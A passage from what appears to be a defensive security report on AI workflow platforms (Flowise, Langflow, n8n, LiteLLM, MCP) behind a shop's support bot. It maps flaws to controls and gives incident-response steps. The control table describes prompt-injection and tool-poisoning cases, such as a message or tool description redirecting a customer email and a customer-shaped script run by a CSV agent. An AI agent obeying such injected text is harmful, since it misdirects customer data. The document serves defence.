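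The researchers conclude that the host, transport and supply-chain layers have too little protection. Their data support this for the host and transport layers, where some attacks, such as false messages between agents, have no defence. The claim is weaker for the supply chain because many scanners exist for tool poisoning. Their percentages for whole layers are also unreliable. One table shows the product ToolHive defending against every supply-chain attack, while the attack-by-attack list shows it defending against none.

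### The controls applied to the support bot

No single control would have protected the shop from every flaw. The table separates controls that would have prevented an attack from ones that would only have reduced the damage or the number of possible attackers.

| Flaw | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Flowise runs connector settings as code | Strict parsing | Settings reserved for administrators |
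| A flow author's settings start a program | Stdio off, or approved packages only | A container for each tool server |
| An imported flow starts a program | Stdio off, or an informed approval | A container for each tool server |
| A stranger sends code to Langflow's validator | A syntax check that executes nothing | A login, and no public address for the canvas |
| n8n runs a customer's form answer as an expression | Evaluating the field only once | An isolated expression engine |
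| The CSV agent runs a script shaped by a customer | Keeping that agent out of public flows | An isolated container for the script |
| A message or tool description redirects an email | Tying the recipient to the order | A mail account with few rights |
| An honest tool server reads files it shouldn't | A repaired version of the tool | A container without secrets |

The shop can switch off stdio without losing any of the bot's functions, because the delivery company runs the parcel tracker on its own server and the database and email connectors come with the platform. Taking the canvas off the public internet is also easy, since only employees use it. The redirected email needs a separate safeguard because the attacker uses a tool for its intended purpose, which neither a container nor a login would block.

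### Why maintainers keep risky features

Maintainers have legitimate reasons to keep stdio and code blocks. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) advises clients to support stdio whenever possible, and many useful tools work only over it. Flowise's *Tools and MCP* guide calls the Custom MCP connector its most powerful feature, because users can connect any MCP server. If a platform removed code blocks, users would go elsewhere for jobs that no ready-made connector covers.

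Safer designs take time to build, and they break existing setups. n8n's users have had to replace a helper function, run extra containers and give up unverified packages. Obsidian Security criticizes Flowise's filters but finds it understandable that young projects put adoption first. It expects more of them once other companies depend on their software.

These arguments justify offering the features, especially to one person working on their own computer, but they are much weaker as a case for enabling them by default on a shared server. An administrator who needs stdio can enable it after reading a warning, but one who has never heard of it won't know to disable it. Some new users would copy the setting from a tutorial without reading the warning, but the others would be safer than they are now.

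### After finding an exposed, outdated server

An update closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder or make a stolen password useless. An administrator who finds an old installation open to the internet should assume that someone may already have used it, and work in this order:

1. Block access to the server from the internet, along with its outgoing connections. Keep a copy of the disk and the logs before changing anything else.
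2. Revoke the server's credentials at the services that issued them. The bot will stop working, but so will any copies.
3. Install a current release on a clean machine. For Langflow that means at least version 1.13.1, and for Flowise at least 3.1.3 with stdio switched off.
4. Review flows before moving them across, and remove unknown accounts, API keys and MCP servers.
5. Create new credentials with fewer rights, and enter them only on the new server.
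6. Confirm from outside the network that the canvas is unreachable and that the server refuses requests without a login.

If an update has to wait, administrators can sometimes block the vulnerable addresses at a reverse proxy, as Safety recommends for LiteLLM's two test addresses. Tech For Dev points out that this gains time but does nothing about credentials an intruder has already taken.

The most useful evidence in the old server's records is often a program that the platform had no reason to start. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30623* suggests comparing the programs that LiteLLM launches with the ones it normally uses, and deleting any MCP server whose command nobody approved. A clean log doesn't rule out an intrusion, since an intruder can switch off the audit log, as one did on VulnCheck's decoys.

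The credentials to replace include those on the platform's credentials page, but also tokens typed into flows, environment variables, cloud keys available to the machine, keys for logging in to other servers, and API keys that the platform issued. The key that signs login tokens also needs replacing, because a thief who has it can create valid tokens even after every user has changed their password. Rotating n8n's encryption key is not a substitute, because it only changes how n8n stores credentials from then on. An intruder who has already read a stored mail password can still log in to the mail account.

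The administrator should then check the mail, database, cloud and model accounts for unexplained activity since the day the server first ran a vulnerable version. Unexpected charges for model use are a common sign of a stolen key. If the intruder could have read the order database, the shop may have to inform its customers and the data protection authority.
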